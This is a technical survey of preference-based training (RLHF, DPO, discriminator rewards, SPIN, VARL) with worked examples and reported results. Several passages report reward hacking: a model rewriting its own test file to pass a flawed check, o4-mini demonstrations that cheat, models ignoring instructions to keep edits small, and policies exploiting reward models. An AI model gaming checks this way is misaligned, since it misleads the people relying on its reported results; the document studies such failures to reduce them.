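During reinforcement learning, developers usually apply the KL penalty by subtracting β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of each answer y. This lowers the score of answers that the policy gives more often than the anchor did, and raises the score of those it gives less often. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues also made it part of the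 task. They asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. As long as one answer has a higher score after the penalty than another, the policy can gain by moving some probability to it. At the optimum, r(y) – β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

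π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy takes the anchor's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose that developers have fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, so that the anchor gives A, B and C with the demonstrators' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model gives B a score of 1 and the others 0. With β = 0.5, the factor for B is exp(2), or about 7.4, so the three weights are 0.6, 2.22 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum of 2.92 gives the second row of this table:

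| Scores for A, B, C | β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (anchor) | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

A and C have equal scores, so A remains six times as common as C, as it was among the demonstrators. The penalty preserves the anchor's proportions between answers that the reward model scores equally. When β falls to 0.1, the factor for B rises to about 22,000 and the other answers practically disappear, although the scores have not changed.

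In the last row, the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2, and this answer, which demonstrators gave one time in ten, becomes the policy's most common. The exponential can raise the probability of a rare bad answer that the reward model overrates in the same way as that of a rare excellent one, and stronger optimization makes the problem of overrated answers worse.

The anchor also limits how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare answer. Suppose the anchor gives a brilliant answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer scores 3 points more than every other answer. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives it only about 4% of the time. If the anchor never gives an answer, the optimal policy never gives it either, whatever its score.

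### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is expensive and sometimes unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the score:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 becomes

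P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) – β ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

which contains only the probabilities that the policy and the anchor give to the two answers. Developers can put this into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the comparisons directly, as they would train a classifier.

In the toy case with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives B with probability 0.76 and A with probability 0.21. The formula gives 0.5 × ln(0.76/0.3) − 0.5 × ln(0.21/0.6), or about 1, which matches the gap between the original scores of B and A. A policy trained by DPO on preferences from raters who choose B over A 73% of the time, and who are indifferent between A and C, would therefore match one trained by reinforcement learning on the fitted scores. Both methods depend on the raters in the same way, so if raters wrongly preferred C, DPO would also raise the probability of C.

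DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum, given enough comparisons and a flexible enough policy, but they can behave differently before reaching it. In tests on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions. But DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning trains on what the policy currently produces. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, point out that the mismatch between the stored answers and the policy's own can make training unstable. They suggest two reasons why the full procedure improves on supervised fine-tuning: the reward model generalizes to new answers, and the policy learns from text it generated itself, an advantage that ordinary DPO lacks.

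### The early results

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Collecting new comparisons during training mattered. When all the comparisons came from early in training, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

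Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to write in a more positive or more descriptive style, using 5,000 human judgments that each picked the best of four continuations. People preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarization, where a policy trained on 60,000 judgments mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences.

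Stiennon and colleagues improved on this a year later with larger models and closer supervision of their labellers. Their models summarized Reddit posts, and they measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on preferences achieved 61%, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

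This is good evidence that preference training can produce output that people like better than the demonstrations, but weaker evidence that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time. The demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written, and Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations to test against.

By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had extended the method to general instructions. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, their models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But preference training made the models worse at some standard language tests. The researchers largely fixed this by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text.

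### How developers use preference rewards now

The most detailed recent accounts come from companies that release their models' weights, and these companies mostly reserve preference rewards for work that a program can't check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes verifiers as reliable but narrow, while preference reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, describes a single reinforcement learning stage that uses both, scoring each answer with the verifier or reward model for its type of task.

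Many developers have also replaced the reward model that outputs a single number with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter model discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. It does this for every pair of answers that the policy generates to a prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the change by citing several studies in which generative reward models generalized better than traditional Bradley-Terry models, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

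The advantage of generative reward models seems to depend on size and training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that traditional reward models were still better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that generative ones improved much more with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a generative model correctly predicted preferences between stories 60.0% of the time without special training and 83.2% of the time after reinforcement learning on the judging task.

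Human comparisons now supply a smaller part of the reward. The judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* was trained on two human preference datasets and synthetic safety data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels. It runs reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model and still calls this RLHF. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops traditional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The report says that this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

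Much of the guidance that used to come from comparisons now comes from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A rubric for a medical question might give three points for recommending urgent care, two for asking about other medicines and one for plain language, and a judge model checks each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifier as the simplest rubric, with correctness as its only criterion. Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but they give up part of the original appeal of comparisons, which was that people could recognize a good answer without listing what made it good.

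Developers also vary what they compare an answer with. For *Nemotron 3.5*, NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher", a specialist model for conversation, mainly on preference rewards. The judge compared each of its answers with a fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4 and averaged the scores across criteria. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), about a model from the shopping company Shopee, uses a simpler rule where a reference answer exists. The policy earns 1 if the judge finds its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. Once the policy reliably matches the reference, improving further does not increase its reward.

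NVIDIA and DeepSeek both train specialists first, then train a single student, the final model, to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the student generates. Neither uses a preference score to train the student in this last main stage. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super*, the alignment teacher was responsible for 20% of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second. Maximizing a preference score thus produces a policy whose behaviour the student learns to match.

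### What the method assumes about its judges

The Bradley-Terry model requires reasonably consistent judges, but people often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed on 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Defenders answer that the model allows for disagreement by treating choices as probabilistic. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, and more comparisons average out the noise. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, which limits how much one careless click can distort the scores. Managing labellers well also helps. Stiennon and colleagues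 trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other.

Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of random errors but not of shared ones. If most raters use the same shortcut, the reward model just learns that shortcut more accurately. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their labellers checked for copied sentences to confirm quickly that a summary was accurate, which would help explain why the policy learned to copy. The reward model can also add its own bias. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by making them shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% of the time. Current training recipes still need to correct for this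 bias. *Rufus-Air* subtracts a penalty for length, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds a bonus for good answers that are short.

A single score also puts all answers on one scale. If B beats A 73% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time, the model has to predict that B beats C 88% of the time. It can't represent a cycle in which people prefer B to A, A to C and C to B. Disagreement between groups is a more practical problem. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if every rater were indifferent. Rubrics score each criterion separately, but averaging those scores produces a single number again.

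In Ouyang and colleagues' study, reward models trained on some labellers predicted the choices of others with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, so these people largely shared a scale. But all of them were contractors for the same project, and the researchers say they aligned their models with the preferences of a specific group, not with "human values" in general. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences to use and consider one system serving one user. Stiennon and colleagues say that where people might disagree about good behaviour, developers should hire labellers from the groups that the system affects. That would make the score more representative, though the score would still have to merge those groups' preferences. Rafailov and colleagues mention an older alternative that doesn't use a score. It looks for a von Neumann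 winner, which is a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy.

The hardest assumption to defend is that judges can assess the work. Leike and colleagues concede that their premise, that evaluating work is easier than producing it, fails for yes-or-no questions, where giving an answer takes no effort and checking it may take as much knowledge as finding it. They reply that the user can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. For work too complex for a person to evaluate alone, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which the user trains assistants on simpler tasks and these help evaluate the next, more capable system. A user who can't audit a large program might rely on one assistant to test it and another to look for security holes. Leike and colleagues present this as a research direction that may fail,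 and it depends on the assistants' errors being small enough not to accumulate.

Generative reward models apply a version of this idea, since a judge that reasons can find mistakes that a hurried rater would miss. It is less clear how far to trust them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that its standard judge agreed with human votes on 79% of story pairs, but cautions that this doesn't establish agreement on stories from a policy trained against such a judge. DeepSeek's arrangement has a further weakness, because a policy that believes something false will probably also accept it when judging. *Rufus-Air* dealt with a weak judge more simply. During training on one varied set of prompts, the reward model had trouble scoring the answers reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions, so the final model was trained on a different set.

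## The view that the two are one method

Developers train a discriminator and a preference reward model in much the same way. Each learns from answers labelled better or worse and outputs a higher number for the better ones. Some researchers conclude that the two are one method. This is exactly true for one kind of training data, but the broader versions of the claim rest on approximations that change the result.

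### Pairs in which the demonstration always wins

Suppose developers make comparisons without a judge. For each prompt, they take one answer from the demonstrators and one from a fixed policy ν, and record the demonstration as the winner. They then train a Bradley-Terry scorer s on these pairs.

Take any two answers, a and b. A pair in which the demonstrator wrote a and the policy wrote b has probability μ(a)ν(b), and the reverse has probability μ(b)ν(a). The odds that a wins are the first divided by the second. The Bradley-Terry model gives odds of exp(s(a) – s(b)), so the best scorer satisfies

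s(a) – s(b) = log(μ(a)/ν(a)) – log(μ(b)/ν(b))

The score is therefore the log density ratio, log(μ/ν), plus a constant for each prompt. The log ratio is also the logit of the best discriminator. In the toy case with the untrained policy, A comes from the demonstrator and C from the policy in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. A wins 15 in 16 of the pairs that contain both, so its score is ln 15, or 2.71, higher than C's. The discriminator's logits for A and C, 1.10 and –1.61, also differ by 2.71.

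Wiliński and colleagues state a slightly weaker form of this result, that a flexible enough scorer ranks answers by the log density ratio. The loss function therefore does not distinguish the two methods. Ye and colleagues, for example, train their discriminator with a Bradley-Terry loss.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. RLHF multiplies the anchor's probabilities by exp(r/β), so the best discriminator between the trained policy's answers and the anchor's has a logit of r/β plus a constant. Knowing which model wrote each answer is therefore enough to recover the preference score. *IR³* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to infer what a model learned from RLHF, and its reconstructed rewards correlated at 0.89 with the true ones.

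### Demonstrations as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and preferences as choices a person makes among options, where the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When the options are all possible behaviours, it is the model of the expert used in AIRL. But nobody observes which options a demonstrator considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing them wrongly can lead to a wrong reward.

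In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) describe GAIL and AIRL as learning from a single ranking, which puts the expert above the current policy. They point out that comparisons can rank all behaviours, which even unlimited demonstrations can't do. A rater can say which of two bad answers is worse, even if no expert would give either.

### RLHF as matching a distribution

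Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from preference training instead. If π* is the optimal policy under the KL penalty, the training objective can be rewritten as

average reward – β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z – β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy, so maximizing RLHF's penalized score is the same as matching π*, which is the anchor reweighted by the scores. AIRL minimizes the same type of divergence, but its target is the demonstrators' distribution, from which developers have samples.

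Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because of this matching, not because it maximizes reward. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning makes text repetitive and less fluent, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning do well. This explains the penalty well, but it doesn't make the target a good one. With a small enough β, the target collapses onto the answers with the highest reward, and any answer that the reward model overrates is too common in it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it, and they take the reward model as given.

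### RLHF as imitation of the preferred answers

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, make the more specific claim that RLHF implicitly imitates the answers that raters chose. Their derivation has two steps:

1. Assume that the policy has the form π₀(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z, and fit r by plain imitation of the chosen answers. This means minimizing –r(y_w) + log Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)), where y_w is a chosen answer and the sum covers every possible answer. Nobody can compute that sum, so replace the anchor with a distribution that gives the chosen and rejected answers in each pair a probability of one half each. Apart from a constant, the result is the Bradley-Terry loss.
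2. Train the final policy to match the one from step 1 by minimizing the reverse KL. This is the RLHF objective in the form that Korbak and colleagues gave it.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that when β is 1, the policy ends up with the distribution of the chosen answers.

The argument depends mostly on the replacement in step 1, which changes the result in the toy case. Suppose the anchor produces both answers in every pair, giving A, B and C with the demonstrators' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raters choose according to scores of 0, 1 and 0. B then makes up 40% of the chosen answers, but a model trained by RLHF with the correct scores gives B 54% of the time when β is 1 and 76% of the time when β is 0.5. Picking the better of two answers can at most double an answer's frequency, while the factor exp(r/β) has no such limit.

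The exact equivalence for demonstrations fails for judged pairs because both answers in a judged pair come from the same distribution, and whether one wins depends on the other. With demonstrations, the winner and the loser come independently from two distributions.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method, DIL (direct imitation learning), that aims at the chosen answers directly. It minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to their distribution, which is the same as maximizing a reward of log(π_chosen/π₀) with a KL penalty whose β is 1. Like DPO, it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so it needs neither a separate discriminator nor reinforcement learning. If u is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the loss for each pair is

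loss = –u_w + ½ u_l²

where w marks the chosen answer and l the rejected one. A different way of estimating the density ratio gives DPO. In practice DIL uses rejected answers to stand in for the anchor's answers. In the toy case this substitution moves its optimum from 40% B back to 54%, the same as RLHF.

The results are encouraging for DIL but fit the theory less well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 46.3 to 38.7, while DIL raised it to 49.0. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DIL again beat DPO, by 32.2 to 21.8, though three other preference methods did better still. Xiao and colleagues attribute DIL's advantage to the probability of the chosen answers. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can make both less likely. In their runs it did make the chosen answers less likely,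 which is odd for a method that supposedly imitates them. GPT-4 also preferred DIL's summaries to the chosen ones 60% of the time. A policy that only matched the chosen summaries should win about half the time, unless the test favoured its most probable outputs.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turn demonstrations into comparisons. Their method, SPIN, starts from a fine-tuned model and repeats these steps:

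1. The current model answers prompts from the demonstration set.
2. The algorithm pairs each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt and counts the demonstration as the winner.
3. It trains a new model on the pairs with a DPO-style loss, using the current model as the anchor.

The new model writes the losing answers for the next round. The ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's serves as the discriminator, with no separate judge. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a closely related method that classifies answers one at a time instead of in pairs.

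Chen and colleagues prove that if a round of SPIN reaches its optimum, the new policy is proportional to

π(y) × (μ(y)/π(y))^(1/λ)

where π is the old policy and λ plays the role of β. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. Getting there depends on λ. In the toy case, a λ of 1 takes the untrained policy to a perfect match in one round. A λ of 0.5 overshoots to 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, and the next round returns the policy to where it started. With a λ of 0.1, every round would overshoot by nine times the original gap in log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for all but the last round without such trouble, presumably because short training kept each round far from its optimum.

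Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model, using demonstrations generated by an OpenAI model. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8 after one round and 63.2 after four, while another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.2. The last round added only 0.2 points, which they took as a sign that the model was near its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ to 5 for the final one, both of which slow learning.

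DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached 61.3 from the same starting point, which was lower than SPIN's score. Running DPO on those pairs after SPIN raised the score to 64.1, so the judged pairs probably contained information that the demonstrations lacked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits how good the model can become.

### What still separates them

Even with the same loss, the methods can differ in who supplies the contrast between answers, whether developers refit the reward, and where training stops. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair wins if authorship decides the winner, and if raters score B 1 point above the others. The second policy gives A with probability 0.9, and B and C with probability 0.05 each.

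| Pair | Authorship, untrained policy | Authorship, policy with too much A | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 10% | 27% |
| A over C | 94% | 25% | 50% |
| B over C | 83% | 75% | 73% |

An authorship score measures how rarely the policy gives an answer compared with the demonstrators. When the demonstrators are compared with the untrained policy, the score ranks A first, although raters prefer B. When they are compared with the second policy, it ranks A last, even though no answer has become better or worse.

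With real text, a scorer may also learn trivial marks of authorship, which is why Damani and colleagues used a feature map. Sun and van der Schaar instead train the scorer to prefer answers from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations over answers from the same model before fine-tuning. For picking the best of several answers, this scorer worked better than ones trained directly on the demonstrations, and about as well as one trained on human comparisons.

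Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators ranked a random demonstration above a random policy answer 83% of the time for an adult audience and 91% for children. But when the discriminators picked the best of 16 answers from one policy, a judge model preferred the pick to a random alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too similar. It probably also matters that all 16 came from the same policy, since recognizing an answer's source can't help to choose between them.

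Knowing who wrote each answer can still replace a judge if one author is reliably better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs that always ranked a 3-billion-parameter model's answer above that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, which was trained from the same starting point on answers that came from much larger models and were judged by GPT-4o. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) finds that pairs of this kind also help with mathematical reasoning.

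Refitting is easier with authorship labels, because the training program already records which answers the policy wrote, while new judgements require a person or a judge model. It is also more necessary, because an authorship ranking can go out of date as soon as the policy changes, whereas a judgement that B is better than A remains true however often the policy gives B.

It is hard to tell how much refitting contributes in practice. Wiliński and colleagues trained one copy of a chat model with DPO on fixed pairs of demonstrations and policy answers, and another with a refitted discriminator. The DPO copy beat the original model 47% of the time, and the discriminator copy beat it 72% of the time. But the discriminator received only eight features of each answer, including another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the average of those two ratings, without a discriminator,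 also gave a 72% win rate, so the features may explain most of the gap.

Where training stops depends on whether the score is refitted and on the KL penalty. Suppose developers freeze the authorship score from the untrained policy and use that policy as the anchor. Training then stops at an exact match with the demonstrators if β is 1, but at a policy that gives A 85% of the time if β is 0.5.

Geng and colleagues report an extreme case, in which a model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The answer with more headings won every pair, so training could always reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards,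 and no pair showed an answer with too many headings. A discriminator refitted on this model's output would have seen many such answers, and the extra headings would have lowered the reward.

A model can also benefit from going beyond the winning answers in its training pairs. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs written entirely by weaker models. DPO raised its average score on eight benchmarks slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on only the winning answers lowered it to 56.1.

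## The case for maximizing a score within limits set by a discriminator

Some researchers train on both kinds of reward. They use a score to define the goal, so that the policy can outdo its demonstrators, and a discriminator to keep the policy's methods close to demonstrated behaviour.

*AMP* (2021), a computer animation paper, divides the work this way. A simulated character earns one reward for completing its task and another, from a discriminator, for moving in a natural style. The task reward is fairly simple to write, but a reward for natural movement is very hard to write. The discriminator doesn't depend on the task, so developers can reuse it for others.

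### VARL

Damani and colleagues built the same division into a method for language models called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The reward for an answer y is

reward = V(y) × D(φ(y))

where V(y) is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails, and φ is the feature map that extracts the properties to compare. A failing answer earns nothing, however human it looks. A passing answer earns more if it resembles the demonstrations.

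Suppose that in the toy case A and B pass the check and C fails. The untrained policy's passing answers are then 40% A and 60% B. The discriminator's examples of policy output include only passing answers, so the best discriminator gives A a score of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60 and B a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33, while C scores 0. Training settles when A and B score the same, which happens when the policy gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. The policy then never gives C, but it matches the demonstrators' two-to-one ratio of A to B. Training on the check alone wouldn't favour any particular mix of A and B.

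The policy's average reward is its pass rate multiplied by the average D of its passing answers. With the best possible discriminator, the average D of passing answers is at most one half. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average D of 0.3 earns 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 earned by one that passes 50% of the time and matches the demonstrations perfectly. The discriminator therefore lowers the reward for unusual methods without ruling them out, and a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh that reduction.

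Multiplication also restricts how developers can turn D into a reward. If they used the logit of D, which is negative whenever D is below one half, a correct answer that looked machine-written would earn less than a wrong one. Using D itself avoids this problem because D is always positive.

Damani and colleagues needed several measures to keep training stable. The discriminator, a copy of the language model with a classification layer, trains alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to change. After that, they update it only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong for the policy. Half of its examples of policy output are a random sample of all the passing answers so far, so that it can still detect faults the policy used to have.

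### Three experiments

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how many tokens each repair inserted or deleted. VARL raised the share of programs that passed every test from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone achieved, and its edits were about as small as people's. The model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Fine-tuning on the human fixes and training on the discriminator alone both kept the edits small but improved accuracy only a little.

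One faulty program stored the result of a sort command that returns nothing, and used the wrong symbol for powers. The fine-tuned model corrected only the symbol. The model trained on tests alone wrote a new program, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest of the program unchanged.

No program can check the quality of a story, so the second experiment used a preference judgement as the check. An AI judge compared each story with one that a Reddit user had written for the same prompt, and the story passed if the judge preferred it. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 25,000 of the human stories. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, evaluated the results, to reduce the effect of any quirks in the training judge that the policy had learned to exploit.

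VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did marginally better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. This is encouraging, but some of those features overlap with the descriptions of tone, plot and originality that the discriminator received, so the test partly measures what the training rewarded. A 22% win rate is also far below the 50% that would match the Reddit writers.

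The third experiment used a check that the model could cheat. The task was to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, a correct answer is 54/2 + 29. The model had to return two files, its solution and the test for it, and was supposed to leave the test unchanged. But the training reward came from running the returned test file, so the model could pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in one in ten of them.

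Damani and colleagues measured cheating as the gap between the pass rate on the returned tests and the pass rate on the original tests. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the flawed check alone soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original tests, and the cheating rate was 1%. Cheating increased around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. The researchers suggest that once cheating had become common, the discriminator classified it as the policy's work, and the reward for cheating collapsed.

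A policy that matched these demonstrations would have cheated about 10% of the time, so matching alone doesn't explain the 1% rate. The rate may have fallen further because the sample of old answers still contained cheats from around step 30, so the discriminator could keep associating cheating with the policy after the policy had mostly stopped. The cheating was also easy to detect, because the discriminator received the altered test file. A cheat that left no trace in the discriminator's input would have earned as much reward as an honest solution.

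### Why the KL penalty did less

A natural alternative is to fine-tune on the demonstrations, then train on the check with a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues tried this with penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On the arithmetic task, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three weights. On stories, the strongest penalty limited the win rate, and the stories were still less human-like than VARL's.

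They attribute this to how each method compares answers. The KL penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse many of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one. The discriminator scores the whole answer, which makes an altered test easy to detect.

This explanation is incomplete. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that, for text, the KL divergence between two policies' token choices, summed over the answer, equals the divergence between their distributions of whole answers. The penalty therefore does rise when a policy shifts to cheating, but only slightly. Suppose the fine-tuned model solves 20% of the puzzles honestly, cheats on 10% and fails on the rest. A policy that always cheats has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from this model. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the check is 1.

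A discriminator penalizes cheating far more heavily. If the policy always cheated and one demonstration in ten contained a cheat, the best discriminator would give a cheat a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09. An honest solution would score almost 1, because hardly any of them would come from the policy.

A larger β would penalize cheating more, but it would discourage honest improvement too. It also wouldn't change the ratio of cheats to honest solutions in the optimal policy. The flawed check gives both the same score, so the penalty keeps them in the anchor's proportions. In this example that means one cheat for every two honest solutions, compared with one for every nine among the demonstrations, if all the demonstrations pass. The anchor is an imperfect copy of the demonstrators, so a policy that stays close to it tends to share its faults. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at stories,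 which lost coherence, got stuck in loops and were further from human stories than before.

The comparison covers only three values of β, all small. The VARL run on stories also used a KL penalty (β = 0.001), because Llama models didn't train stably without one. The results show that a discriminator can add a good deal to a weak KL penalty, but not that developers can do without the penalty.

### Adding the rewards, and comparing raw text

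Developers could add the check and the discriminator's output instead of multiplying them. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheat 0 and any honest attempt 0.5, and honest attempts solve one puzzle in five. Adding the rewards gives a cheat 1 and an honest attempt 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average, so cheating still gets more reward. Multiplying them gives a cheat 0 and an honest attempt 0.1 on average.

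Damani and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Multiplying the rewards worked much better on the arithmetic task, but the choice of rule made little difference for bug fixing. In bug fixing, the discriminator's output rises smoothly as an edit gets smaller, so either rule rewards the policy for making smaller edits. Multiplying also means developers don't have to choose a weight for each reward.

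In another test, the discriminator received the full text of each story instead of a short description, and it relied heavily on length. If human stories are longer than the policy's, such a discriminator rewards longer stories until the policy's are too long, then rewards shorter ones. The length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, and fewer of them passed the check. The short descriptions removed this shortcut by covering plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences per story.

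### Live musical accompaniment

Wu and colleagues used the same combination for a system that plays chords along with a live melody. The system has to choose each chord before it receives the melody note for that moment. Copying existing songs is poor preparation for this because finished songs contain hardly any mistakes or recoveries. The researchers therefore pretrained a small model on songs, then used reinforcement learning so that it could practise on its own output.

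Their main reward measured coherence, meaning how well the chords fit the melody. It came from trained models rather than human comparisons. One set of models learned to match melodies with their original chords, and another learned to tell real pairings from random ones. All the models stayed frozen while the policy trained. The researchers also wrote penalties for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

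The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody, and alternating between two of them is enough to avoid the repetition penalty. The system already had a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, but neither prevented this.

Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator that compared the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs. They call the method GAPT (generative adversarial post-training). The total reward is the equally weighted sum of coherence, the rule penalties and –log(1 – D). The discriminator receives only the chords. When it also received the melody, the chords became less varied and fitted the melody less well, perhaps because the discriminator could then memorize particular songs.

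The main difficulty was keeping the discriminator from learning too fast. If it does, it gives every output from the policy a low reward, and the rewards don't indicate which changes would help. For the first 200 of 1,000 policy updates, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the policy's average discriminator reward over its last three updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63 and means the policy was mostly fooling the discriminator. The discriminator received only 67 updates in the whole run.

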